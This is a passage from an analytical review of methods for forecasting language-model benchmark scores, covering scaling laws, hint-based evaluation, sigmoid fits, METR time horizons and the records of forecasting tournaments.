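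*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines how such relationships change over time. It uses thousands of open models to estimate the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of training compute. On four of six benchmarks, the estimate from one period still fit the next period well. On the hardest MATH problems, this score kept rising, so estimates from older models were too low for what the same compute could later achieve. Each test looked only about three months ahead and did not extend to larger amounts of compute, so the stability on those four benchmarks is modest evidence that longer forecasts would hold.

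### Credit for steps and head starts

Because one mistake can make a model fail a long task, scoring the steps separately can reveal progress with much less testing. Suppose a task has ten independent, equally hard steps. A model that gets each step right 40% of the time completes about one task in 10,000, and at 63% it completes one in 100, which are the two rates from the opening example. Testing every step of 100 tasks once takes 1,000 short runs, which would easily distinguish 40% from 63%. Testing whole tasks would take about 30,000 long runs.

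An average over steps can mislead, though. If a model gets each of nine steps right 95% of the time and the tenth 0.1% of the time, its average step score is about 86%, but it completes fewer than one task in 1,000. Evaluators need a separate success rate for each step, especially the hardest. Hu and colleagues prove that if the success rate on each step follows their scaling formula, progress on the whole task is fast while the easy steps improve, then slows when the hardest step becomes the main limit. A trend fitted to the early gains would therefore predict success too soon.

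There is also a practical difficulty, because a model that fails at step two never shows what it could do at step six. The evaluator can supply the earlier steps. Van Adrichem and colleagues do something similar with mathematics and science questions. They put part of a worked solution in the prompt, either its opening portion or a version with some of the words masked. Then they vary the share revealed, H, from 0 to 100% and fit one curve to all the results:

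score = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(b₁C + b₂H + b₃))

Here C is the logarithm of training compute or model size, F is a floor, and L and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark. The method relies on the finding that a larger hint affects scores much as a larger model does.

In the most striking test, researchers used models trained with at most 10^20 FLOPs to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23. The prediction was within 3 points of the actual score, 25.9%. Without help, the small models scored no more than about 2%, and an ordinary curve fitted to those scores gave a prediction 13 points too low. This thousandfold lead in compute is far longer than the lead from fine-tuning, but it required a stronger kind of hint. At every token, the researchers combined the small model's next-token predictions with those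 of a stronger model that could see the full solution. Written hints alone helped the weakest models too little. Even with the whole solution in the prompt, models trained with less than 10^22 FLOPs scored at most 12%.

Averaging over several training runs also lowered the forecast error. Across forecasts from different starting points, the mean error was 3.3 points with up to three runs at each level of compute, compared with 10.2 points with one run.

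Across GSM8K, competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, using hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3. The 21-point baseline is weak because a curve fitted to several near-zero scores can extrapolate to almost any value. In one case it predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%. The main comparison also excludes combinations of benchmark and model family where every model scored zero. Predicting zero is enough to get those cases right, but including them would help reveal whether a method predicts jumps too often.

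To test an agent, an evaluator could replay the first part of a successful run and let the model continue from there. Van Adrichem and colleagues proposed this but did not test it. It seems the most promising option when each full attempt costs thousands of dollars, although continuing from a perfect start is probably easier for a model than recovering from its own mistakes.

### How often do trends from small models hold?

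*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed a straight line on only 18 of them (39%), once the pre-training loss was suitably transformed. On the rest, scores changed direction, jumped, varied erratically, showed no clear trend or fell as models improved.

The 39% figure measures one kind of predictability. Tasks with a sudden rise count as irregular, even though an S-curve fits them better and someone with data from the whole curve could forecast them. This is little help to an evaluator who only has data from the bottom of the curve.

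The trends also depended on how researchers ran the experiment. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used different models, prompts and numbers of answer choices. On CoQA, a question-answering test, changing the text used to measure the loss changed which training data looked better. Lourie and colleagues describe this as a problem with current practice and leave open whether better methods could solve it.

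In reply, Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 training experiments and fitted a power law to the logarithm of accuracy. On 12 benchmarks, it predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute with an average error of 2 points. However, they fitted it only to models scoring at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The result is good evidence against the claim that task scores are generally unpredictable, but it doesn't address scores near chance.

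The sceptics' lead author, Lourie, has since become more optimistic about small experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that even models with 4 million parameters follow a scaling law for pre-training loss if researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. No law was visible when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, while with 256 the law was accurate. Some irregular results in other studies may therefore come from badly tuned small models. But they forecast loss, not benchmark scores, and they warn that small errors grow when researchers extrapolate.

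### What outsiders can measure on closed models

Most frontier models are closed, so outsiders can prompt them but cannot freely inspect or retrain them. This rules out several of the most informative measurements.

| Measurement | What it requires | Possible on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | An automatic checker and enough money | Yes |
| Probability of the right answer | Probabilities for every option | Only if the developer provides them |
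| Fine-tuning forecast | Checkpoints, their losses and practice examples | Generally only for the developer |
| Scores on other benchmarks | Results from many models | Yes |
| Scores for separate steps | Tasks that testers can divide and check | Yes |
| Written hints | Worked solutions | Yes |
| Blending with a stronger model | Both models' token preferences and a shared vocabulary | Generally only for the developer |

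Developers often keep training compute and loss secret, so outsiders also need something else to plot their measurements against. They can use the capability values of Ruan and colleagues, which come from ordinary test results. An evaluator could sample several generations of older models many times on a new benchmark, or give them hints, and plot the success rates against these values. Older models are also usually cheaper to run, which matters when most attempts will fail.

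## Can a sigmoid fitted to past scores date saturation?

Someone who cannot run any models still has the published scores and their dates. The usual forecasting method is to fit a sigmoid to the frontier score over calendar time and read off when the curve nears its ceiling. If the chance level is 0 and the ceiling is 100%, the fit can be done with a ruler on a plot of log odds against date, because a logistic curve is a straight line on that plot. The score reaches 50% where the line crosses zero.

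### One answer more or less

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and the best systems get 1, 2 and 4 of them right in three tests half a year apart. The log odds of these scores are −4.60, −3.89 and −3.18. The best-fitting line through them rises by 1.42 a year and reaches 50% about 2.2 years after the last test. But each score depends on only a few correct answers, so changing one of them can move the date a lot.

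| Right answers in the three tests | Years from the last test to a score of 50% |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 2.2 |
| 2, 2, 4 | 4.6 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3.1 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 1.8 |

One more right answer in the first test, which could be luck, more than doubles the predicted wait. This is partly because the fitting method gives the first score as much weight as the third, even though the first is much noisier. But weighting the scores by their reliability only shortens the wait from 4.6 years to about 4.2. If the first score were zero, the forecaster would have to replace it with a small number. The predicted wait would be nine months with 0.1%, the value Epoch AI uses in its index, and 17 months with 0.5%.

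The slope of 1.42 has a standard error of about 1.1. A slope one standard error lower puts a score of 50% nearly 13 years away, and one standard error higher puts it one year away. With 1,000 questions and the same percentages, the range narrows to 1.7–3.2 years. Higher scores help about as much as more questions do. If the three scores on 100 questions were 20%, 34% and 51%, the slope would be the same but its standard error would be 0.3, and a score of 90% would be 1.2 to 2.1 years away.

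### Where will the curve flatten out?

So far the ceiling has been fixed at 100%. If the forecaster has to estimate it too, low scores are no help, because the bottom of a logistic curve is practically an exponential:

p ≈ c × e^(k(x − m))

A curve with a lower ceiling c and an earlier midpoint m gives almost the same early scores as one with a higher ceiling and a later midpoint. Statisticians call the ceiling "not identifiable" from such data. For the scores of 1%, 2% and 4%, the best-fitting curves with ceilings of 100% and 50% differ by less than 0.01 points at each date. A year after the last test, they reach 14.6% and 13.5%, a difference too small for a 100-question test to detect. The difference would start to show only after two years, when the curves reach 41% and 31%.

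*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) fitted some 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data and tabulated the errors. Its rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives nearly the same rule with 95% confidence. The three scores above cover 4% of the range, and the first has an error of about 100%.

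The errors also tend to place the ceiling too early and too low. Modis, who reports making at least 15,000 such fits to historical data, warns that the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisy data make this worse. To compensate, he makes several fits with different weights and keeps the one with the highest ceiling, within reason. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, though he points out that this error is within the range given in the tables.

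Benchmark scores are an easier case than most because they can't go above 100%, but flawed questions can put the real ceiling well below 100%. Epoch AI gives error rates of 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4 in the first version of FrontierMath, so a perfect mathematician would score about 57% and 60%, respectively. Before fitting its capability index, Epoch AI rescales scores so that guessing counts as 0 and the highest attainable score as 100%. A raw 40% on Tiers 1–3 becomes 70%.

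With a ceiling of 57%, a sigmoid fitted to the scores of 1%, 2% and 4% would reach 50% in about 3.2 years instead of 2.2, and would never reach 60%. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the revised Tier 4, which it could not have done on the old version unless it had matched the wrong answers in the key. Errors like these are probably hardest to find when scores are low, because there are few good solutions to compare with the answer key.

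### Forecasts tested on later models

The fairest test of a fitted curve is to fit it without the later models and compare its forecasts with their actual scores. Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, studied how BIG-bench scores depend on training compute, and found that the total over many tasks was predictable but individual tasks were not. This would be expected if scores on different tasks jump at different amounts of compute, since the jumps average out to a gradual climb. That makes a narrow benchmark whose tasks are all alike harder to forecast.

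In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to predict a model's benchmark score from its training compute or release date. Two fit a sigmoid directly from compute or date to the score. The other four first fit a straight line from compute or date to a general measure of capability, then fit a sigmoid from that measure to the score. The measure is either the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers, or a weighted average of benchmark scores similar to Ruan and colleagues' first combination.

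They divided 38 models into four groups by release date. On six benchmarks, they fitted the curves to the earlier groups and forecast the frontier scores in the next group. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points, a measure of the typical error that gives large errors more weight.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
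|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the average of other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts that started from the release date were more accurate when they went through a general measure, probably because that measure draws on more data than a single benchmark does. The exact ranking of the routes is unreliable, since few frontier models fell into each test period and some periods lasted only two months. A typical error of 8 to 12 points over a few months is decent for a score in the middle of its range, but too large to predict whether a score of 2% will soon be 10%.

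Pimpale and colleagues then used release date and Elo rating to forecast scores on three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, the cybersecurity test Cybench, and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks where a human expert scores 1. They made separate forecasts for their own simple harness and for the best public ones, except on RE-Bench, where they had only METR's results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple harness | Same, best harness | Target and expected date | 95% interval for the date |
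|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1 in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The target dates for the first two assume the best harness. With the simple harness, SWE-bench Verified reaches 90% in January 2028, nearly two years later. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with one harness and 62% with another, so a forecaster who mixes harnesses can easily mistake a better harness for a better model.

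RE-Bench has by far the widest interval, at almost eight years. It had results for only eight models. It also has no natural maximum, so Pimpale and colleagues had to assume a ceiling, and they chose 1.67 based on estimates of the best achievable performance on each task.

In August 2025, scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising a little more slowly than the forecast implied. Aaron Staley, commenting that month on *tdko's Shortform* by tdo (2025), a LessWrong thread, put the best score at 75%. A straight line in log odds from 62% at the turn of 2025 to the forecast 87% passes through about 80% in August. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, because their method did not account for the new reasoning models. An error of about five points after half a year is in line with the back-tests, but this is a single check on a benchmark where the best score was already above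 50%.

Even a nearly complete score history can leave the shape of the curve uncertain. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted a logistic curve, a straight line and a Gompertz curve to the frontier scores on five benchmarks. A Gompertz curve is a lopsided S that is steepest at about 37% of its ceiling and then flattens slowly. The table compares the fits by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A lower AIC is better, and differences of less than about 2 mean little.

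| Benchmark | Data points | Logistic | Gompertz | Line | Ceiling of the chosen curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% (logistic) |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | none (line) |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | none (line) |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% (Gompertz) |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% (logistic) |

The logistic and Gompertz curves are never more than 1.3 apart, so the data can't show which is right, but they give different saturation dates. If a score takes a year to climb from 10% to 50% of its ceiling, a logistic curve takes another 1.3 years to reach 95%, and a Gompertz curve takes another 2.2. HumanEval's fitted ceiling is 104%, which is impossible, and a straight line has no ceiling.

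The curves also have four parameters each, which is a lot for seven points. The usual correction for small samples would add 20 to the logistic curve's AIC on MMLU and 3 to the line's, and the line would then have the lower AIC. None of this tests forecasting, since every curve was fitted to all the data.

In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a sigmoid held up slightly better from one period to the next than a more flexible curve did. But those tests stayed within the range of the data, and a forecast of saturation has to go beyond it.

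### A measure without a ceiling

METR's time horizon is a harder case, because task lengths have no maximum. To calculate it, METR pays skilled people to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed (using the geometric mean). For tasks without reliable times, it relies on estimates. It runs each model six times per task and fits

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

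where t is the human time for the task, β sets how quickly success falls off with length, and h is the 50% horizon. This is a logistic curve in task length, with no dates in it. To get a trend, METR then fits a straight line to ln h against the models' release dates, which amounts to assuming exponential growth. The original 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

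METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve over time. Growth has shown no sign of slowing, and when all the data lie on the left side of the curve, small differences in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes". This is the same trade-off between ceiling and midpoint, but here no known maximum constrains the ceiling.

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The recent trend is more sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, the doubling time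 for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while the doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days.

METR's task suite also has few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, counts only 14 in the range that mattered for the leading models of the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. The horizon has no upper limit, but once a model solves nearly every task in the suite, METR has to extrapolate, because the length at which the model would succeed half the time is beyond most of the tasks.

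Equal steps in human time may also not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 models and compared this with how long the tasks take people. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A model line improving at a constant rate would make the first gain quickly and then seem to slow down, and someone fitting a sigmoid could mistake the slowdown for an approaching ceiling.

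### Did growth start to slow in June 2025?

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons by model release date. The data covered 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fit placed the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, at 6 June 2025. METR's original paper had reported that a sigmoid's inflection point would lie far in the future.

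A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. According to tdo, METR's figures around the inflection date were 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 (April 2025) and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 (July), so the curve implies that horizons would level off at roughly three to four hours.

The result depends heavily on the last few models, because Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon rather than in its logarithm. A 10% miss on a two-hour horizon therefore counts 14,400 times as much as a 10% miss on a one-minute horizon, so most of the data from 2019 onwards has almost no influence on the fit. On a linear scale, the recent models lie close to a straight line, which a sigmoid fits well near its midpoint, but an exponential fits them too. The horizon rose from 92 minutes for o3 to 137 minutes for GPT-5 in less than four months, a doubling time of about 197 days,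 which is close to METR's long-run figure.

Ge and colleagues also offer a model with an explanation behind it. It treats the horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning training that began with o1:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Here d is the release date, b and r are sigmoids for the base model and for reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The reasoning term applies only to models with reasoning training. They prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows roughly exponentially at first, then more slowly as each component flattens, and levels off after the last inflection point. In their fit, the inflection point is in November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

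On this view, METR's exponential depends on new breakthroughs arriving in time to replace the old ones. That seems right, but it isn't a reason to reject the exponential, since a long trend already allows for breakthroughs at roughly the usual rate. Modis gave marketers the same answer when they asked how a competitor's powerful new product would affect his sales forecasts. The forecast depends largely on whether the forecaster gives each breakthrough its own sigmoid or draws one trend through all of them, and the fit doesn't show which is right.

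The reported errors don't settle the question either, because they evidently reflect the fitting methods as much as the shape of progress. The simple sigmoid has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential and 204 for the two-part model, but it was the only one of the three fitted to minimise this error. Ge and colleagues also tried the two-part model with exponentials in place of sigmoids. That version can reproduce METR's curve almost exactly if γ₂ is close to zero, yet its error was 2,875, over eight times METR's.

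Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison unfair, note that they tested nothing on new data, describe continued exponential growth as plausible, and say they aim to show how fragile existing forecasts are. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they argue that the increase "is not exponential". The more modest claim that existing forecasts are fragile is sound, and their own work supports it, since the same data gave one curve that had already passed its inflection point and another whose main source of growth was still four months from its own.

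The forecast failed almost at once. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its page on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper came out. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that model's horizon as about five hours, which was already above the implied ceiling. In February 2026 METR added Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. The 95% interval was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had nearly saturated the suite, but even the lower bound was above the ceiling. By May METR had also added GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and that month it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

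METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026 with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The table shows the horizon each trend would have predicted for November 2026, starting from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025.

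| Basis | 50% horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid with its inflection point in June 2025 | under 4 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days (trend since 2019) | about 12 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days (trend since 2023) | about 28 hours |
| Reported for recent models | about 40 hours |

The two-part model's forecast was also too low, because it flattens below an exponential that was itself too low. The comparison is rough, because METR changed its tasks along the way and a working week is a round number, but no plausible correction would bring 40 hours down to 4. The episode shows that it was wrong to infer slow growth from those 15 models, but not that exponentials forecast well in general, since the exponential trends were also too low.

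METR's trend also covers only work that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. A curve fitted to checkable tasks may be little help in predicting when scores will rise on tasks like this, which a program can't check.

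### Expecting a trend to last as long as it has

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) gave the paper by Ge and colleagues first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". The runners-up were official forecasts that solar power's growth would slow and United Nations projections that falling birth rates would level off, both of which failed year after year. Alexander accepts that every exponential must eventually flatten, but argues that it is a mistake to assume this will happen around the time someone fits the curve.

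The best remedy, on this account, is to understand what drives the trend. Epidemiologists can forecast the peak of an epidemic because they know how fast the disease spreads and how many people are left to infect. If nobody understands the process, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a trend will last about as long again as it has already lasted. The reasoning is that an observer who arrives at a random moment is unlikely to have arrived just before the end. With the Pareto distribution that Alexander assumes, the chance that a trend of age T ends within the next s years is

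s / (T + s)

Counted from 2019, the AI trend was seven years old, which gives it an even chance of lasting at least seven more years and a 22% chance of ending within two. Alexander argues that anyone who predicts an earlier end should either present a model of the process or explain why they reject this default estimate.

The default is better than predicting an end whenever growth looks excessive, but the 22% depends on a start date that Alexander admits is arbitrary. The rule is supposed to predict when a trend changes shape, and METR's trend had already changed shape by getting faster. The chance of an end within two years is 37% if we count from the start of 2023, when METR's faster doubling time begins, and 55% if we count from the first reasoning model in September 2024. Alexander also wonders what a Pareto distribution could mean for AI. In the version used here, the average remaining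 time is infinite, so the seven years can only be a median.

The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people write about a trend when it has become striking, which may be late in its course. A list of plateaus that forecasters predicted too early can't show how often such predictions are wrong, because nobody has made the matching list of exponentials that forecasters extended too far. Alexander's own example of airspeed records would belong on that second list, since they rose through several generations of engine and then stopped.

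The rule is very crude for a new benchmark. If no system has solved any of the tasks in the first six months, the rule gives a 50% chance of a first success in the next six, regardless of what the tasks are. It also doesn't apply to a score of 80%, which can rise only 20 more points however long it has been rising.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* forecasts a slowdown by identifying a cause, the approach Alexander prefers. It puts recent growth in the horizon at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and attributes the faster pace to developers rapidly increasing the compute they use for reinforcement learning from a small base. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of all compute, it can grow only as fast as the total, so the post expects slower progress in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not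 arrived by November 2026. Outsiders could test this forecast before growth in the horizon slows by estimating how much of their compute developers use for reinforcement learning.

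## How did forecasters read low first scores, and how did they fare?

Forecasters can use more than a benchmark's past scores. Researchers may have methods they haven't yet tried on it, a company may have decided to work on it, and scores on similar tests may have followed a familiar pattern. Since 2021, several groups have recorded forecasts for benchmarks with low scores and later compared them with the results, which gives some evidence of how well people weigh this information.

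### What the designers calculated

A benchmark's designers are usually the first to interpret a low score on it. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need 10^35 parameters to score 40% on MATH, assuming a log-linear trend, in which every tenfold increase in size adds the same number of points. Their GPT-2 models gained 1.5 points from a fifteenfold increase in size, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining the remaining 33 points would take 26 more tenfold increases.

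A straight line in log odds through the same two scores reaches 40% at about 10^19 parameters. Both estimates are far out of reach, but they differ by a factor of 10^16, so the result depended mostly on the scale used for the scores. There was also little trend to extend, since GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters scored 5.2%, less than a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and extra training in mathematics.

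Hendrycks and colleagues' doubts about scaling were specific to MATH, and they expected larger models to solve the programming test HumanEval. They also noticed some signs of ability on MATH, such as scores of up to 15% on the easiest problems and written solutions that stayed on topic even when they were wrong.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) made a similar calculation in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* for GSM8K, whose problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on about 7,500 problems, extended the trend, and estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3, to score 80%. They also guessed that the largest GPT-3 would need at least a hundred times as much training data to reach that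 score.

The rest of their paper describes a method in which one model writes 100 solutions to each problem and a second model, the verifier, picks the one most likely to be right. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Eight months later, the largest Minerva model scored 78.5% on GSM8K with a majority vote, according to *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*.

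In December 2023, *TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) reported a score of 81.5% from two models with 1.3 billion parameters each, one writing solutions and the other choosing among them. The researchers had fine-tuned on 12.3 million problems generated by GPT-3.5, over 1,600 times as many as in the original training set. The guess about data was much closer than the one about parameters, although it concerned a different model.

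Both groups calculated what it would take to solve the benchmark with the methods they had, and used the absurd answer to argue for better ones. Neither was predicting a date, so it is a mistake to read these numbers as forecasts. Cobbe and colleagues themselves call their extrapolation naive. Some people did see MATH as hopeless, though. When it came out, at least one person told its creators that the dataset was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

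### The Hypermind contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and one of those creators, commissioned forecasts in 2021 through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 people forecast what the best score on each of four benchmarks would be at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, Something Something v2, which tests recognition of actions in videos, and a version of the image test CIFAR-10 that measures robustness, meaning how often a classifier is still right after an adversary has subtly altered the pictures.

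| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 1.9 too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 0.4 too low |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 0.1 too low |
| CIFAR-10 (robustness) | 70.4% | 66.6% | 0.2 too high |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, the forecasters had thought a score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. But robustness improved more slowly than they expected. Their largest error by far was on the benchmark with the lowest starting score, though four benchmarks are too few to show a pattern.

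The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the forecasters made their predictions. They expected it to reach about 13% by June 2022, a rise of 0.7 in log odds, but it reached about 50%, a rise of 2.6. Their forecasts for the following three years were 21%, 31% and 52%. The whole forecast is close to a straight line in log odds, rising by 2.7 in total, so the forecasters had predicted a reasonable S-curve. But nearly all the progress they expected by 2025 had happened by June 2022.

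Steinhardt was surprised by how steeply even their forecasts rose, and wrote in 2021 that the top of his own range for 2025 might have been below 50%. The best score had reached 94.8% by January 2025, according to Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus.

### What if Minerva had come out two days later?

Minerva accounts for the entire rise in the best published score, which was still about 7% until its paper came out. As Planned Obsolescence points out, that was one day before the deadline. If Google had published two days later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and people might now cite the contest as an example of excessive optimism. But the forecast for June 2023 would still have been much too low. Forecasters expected 21%, and the best score by then was 69.6%.

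The Minerva researchers also tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest public model, and it scored 19.1% on MATH. So a publicly available model already scored well above the forecast without Minerva's special training. In an earlier paper, researchers had tested it on only 90 of the problems. The published frontier score reflects only the results that someone has tested and reported, so forecasters who started from 6.9% may have been starting too low.

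The forecasters had several possible excuses: Hypermind limited how wide a distribution they could enter on some questions, prizes averaged only about $80 per person for each benchmark, and the best forecasters may not have taken part. None of these explains much of the error on MATH. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who had published his own predictions, said he had not used the full width allowed on that question. He thought that even with a better interface, the actual score of 50.3% would very probably have been above his 95th percentile. On MMLU, he thought the limit might have been decisive.

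Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI. They used a tool without the limit to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. Minerva's score was at about the 75th percentile of their distribution, so they had given only about a one-in-four chance that even the best score in 2026 would be higher.

### The 2022 tournament

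The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, including experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy. Four of its resolved questions concern AI results on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems matched a gold medal in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to each actual outcome, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

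| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For a continuous score, such a probability depends on how wide a range counts as the outcome, so comparing the groups is more informative than the exact figures. The experts did better on all four. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that, a year after the gold medal, several AI systems had a perfect score at the 2026 Olympiad. They solved even the hardest problem, which was of a kind that no model had solved in 2025.

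The superforecasters may have done worse partly because they hadn't kept up with the news. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) looks at their first-round forecasts for MATH in 2024, which had a 95th percentile of only 55%. Minerva had reached 50% around the time the forecasts were due, and Steinhardt thinks the superforecasters failed to take it into account. They raised their forecasts in the second round.

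The experts may also have been more optimistic about technology in general. On climate questions, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The experts' median forecast was that devices would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Expecting fast progress in one's own field would make forecasts more accurate on AI benchmarks but less accurate on carbon capture. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

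Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual, but it did not beat trend extrapolation either. These results are a reason to be wary of trusting judgement over a plain trend, but they are weaker evidence about AI benchmarks. According to the institute, the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A benchmark score that is about to jump is the opposite case, and for MATH in June 2022, a forecast of no change would have been even worse than Hypermind's.

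*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examines 69 resolved questions from a set commissioned in 2019. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers, with no clear bias overall. None of the biggest surprises felt to Prieto like the Minerva case, in which a paper broke the record just before the deadline.

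### Did forecasters learn?

After the first Hypermind results, Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group preparing a forecast for June 2023, described in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022). They began by listing ways to improve on Minerva and estimating how much each would add to its score on MATH.

| Possible improvement | Estimated gain in points |
|---|---|
| A better way than majority vote to choose among solutions | 8, possibly 25 |
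| Fine-tuning on more data | about 5 |
| A better-trained version of the underlying model | about 4 |
| Better prompting for step-by-step solutions | 3 to 5, possibly 10 |
| A larger model | about 2 |

They did not expect all of these to happen within a year. Steinhardt expected a gain of 21 points if a large organisation tried to raise the score, with an even chance of more or less. He estimated how likely anyone was to try by counting how often new language models and new papers on mathematical reasoning had appeared, and put the chance of no significant progress at about 12%.

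He also looked at past progress. The MATH score had risen by about 2.9 points a month, and continuing at that pace would have given 85% by June 2023. Since scores on other benchmarks had often risen quickly and then slowed, he assumed 60% of that pace, which gave 71%. After a small adjustment towards Metaculus forecasts, his median was 73%.

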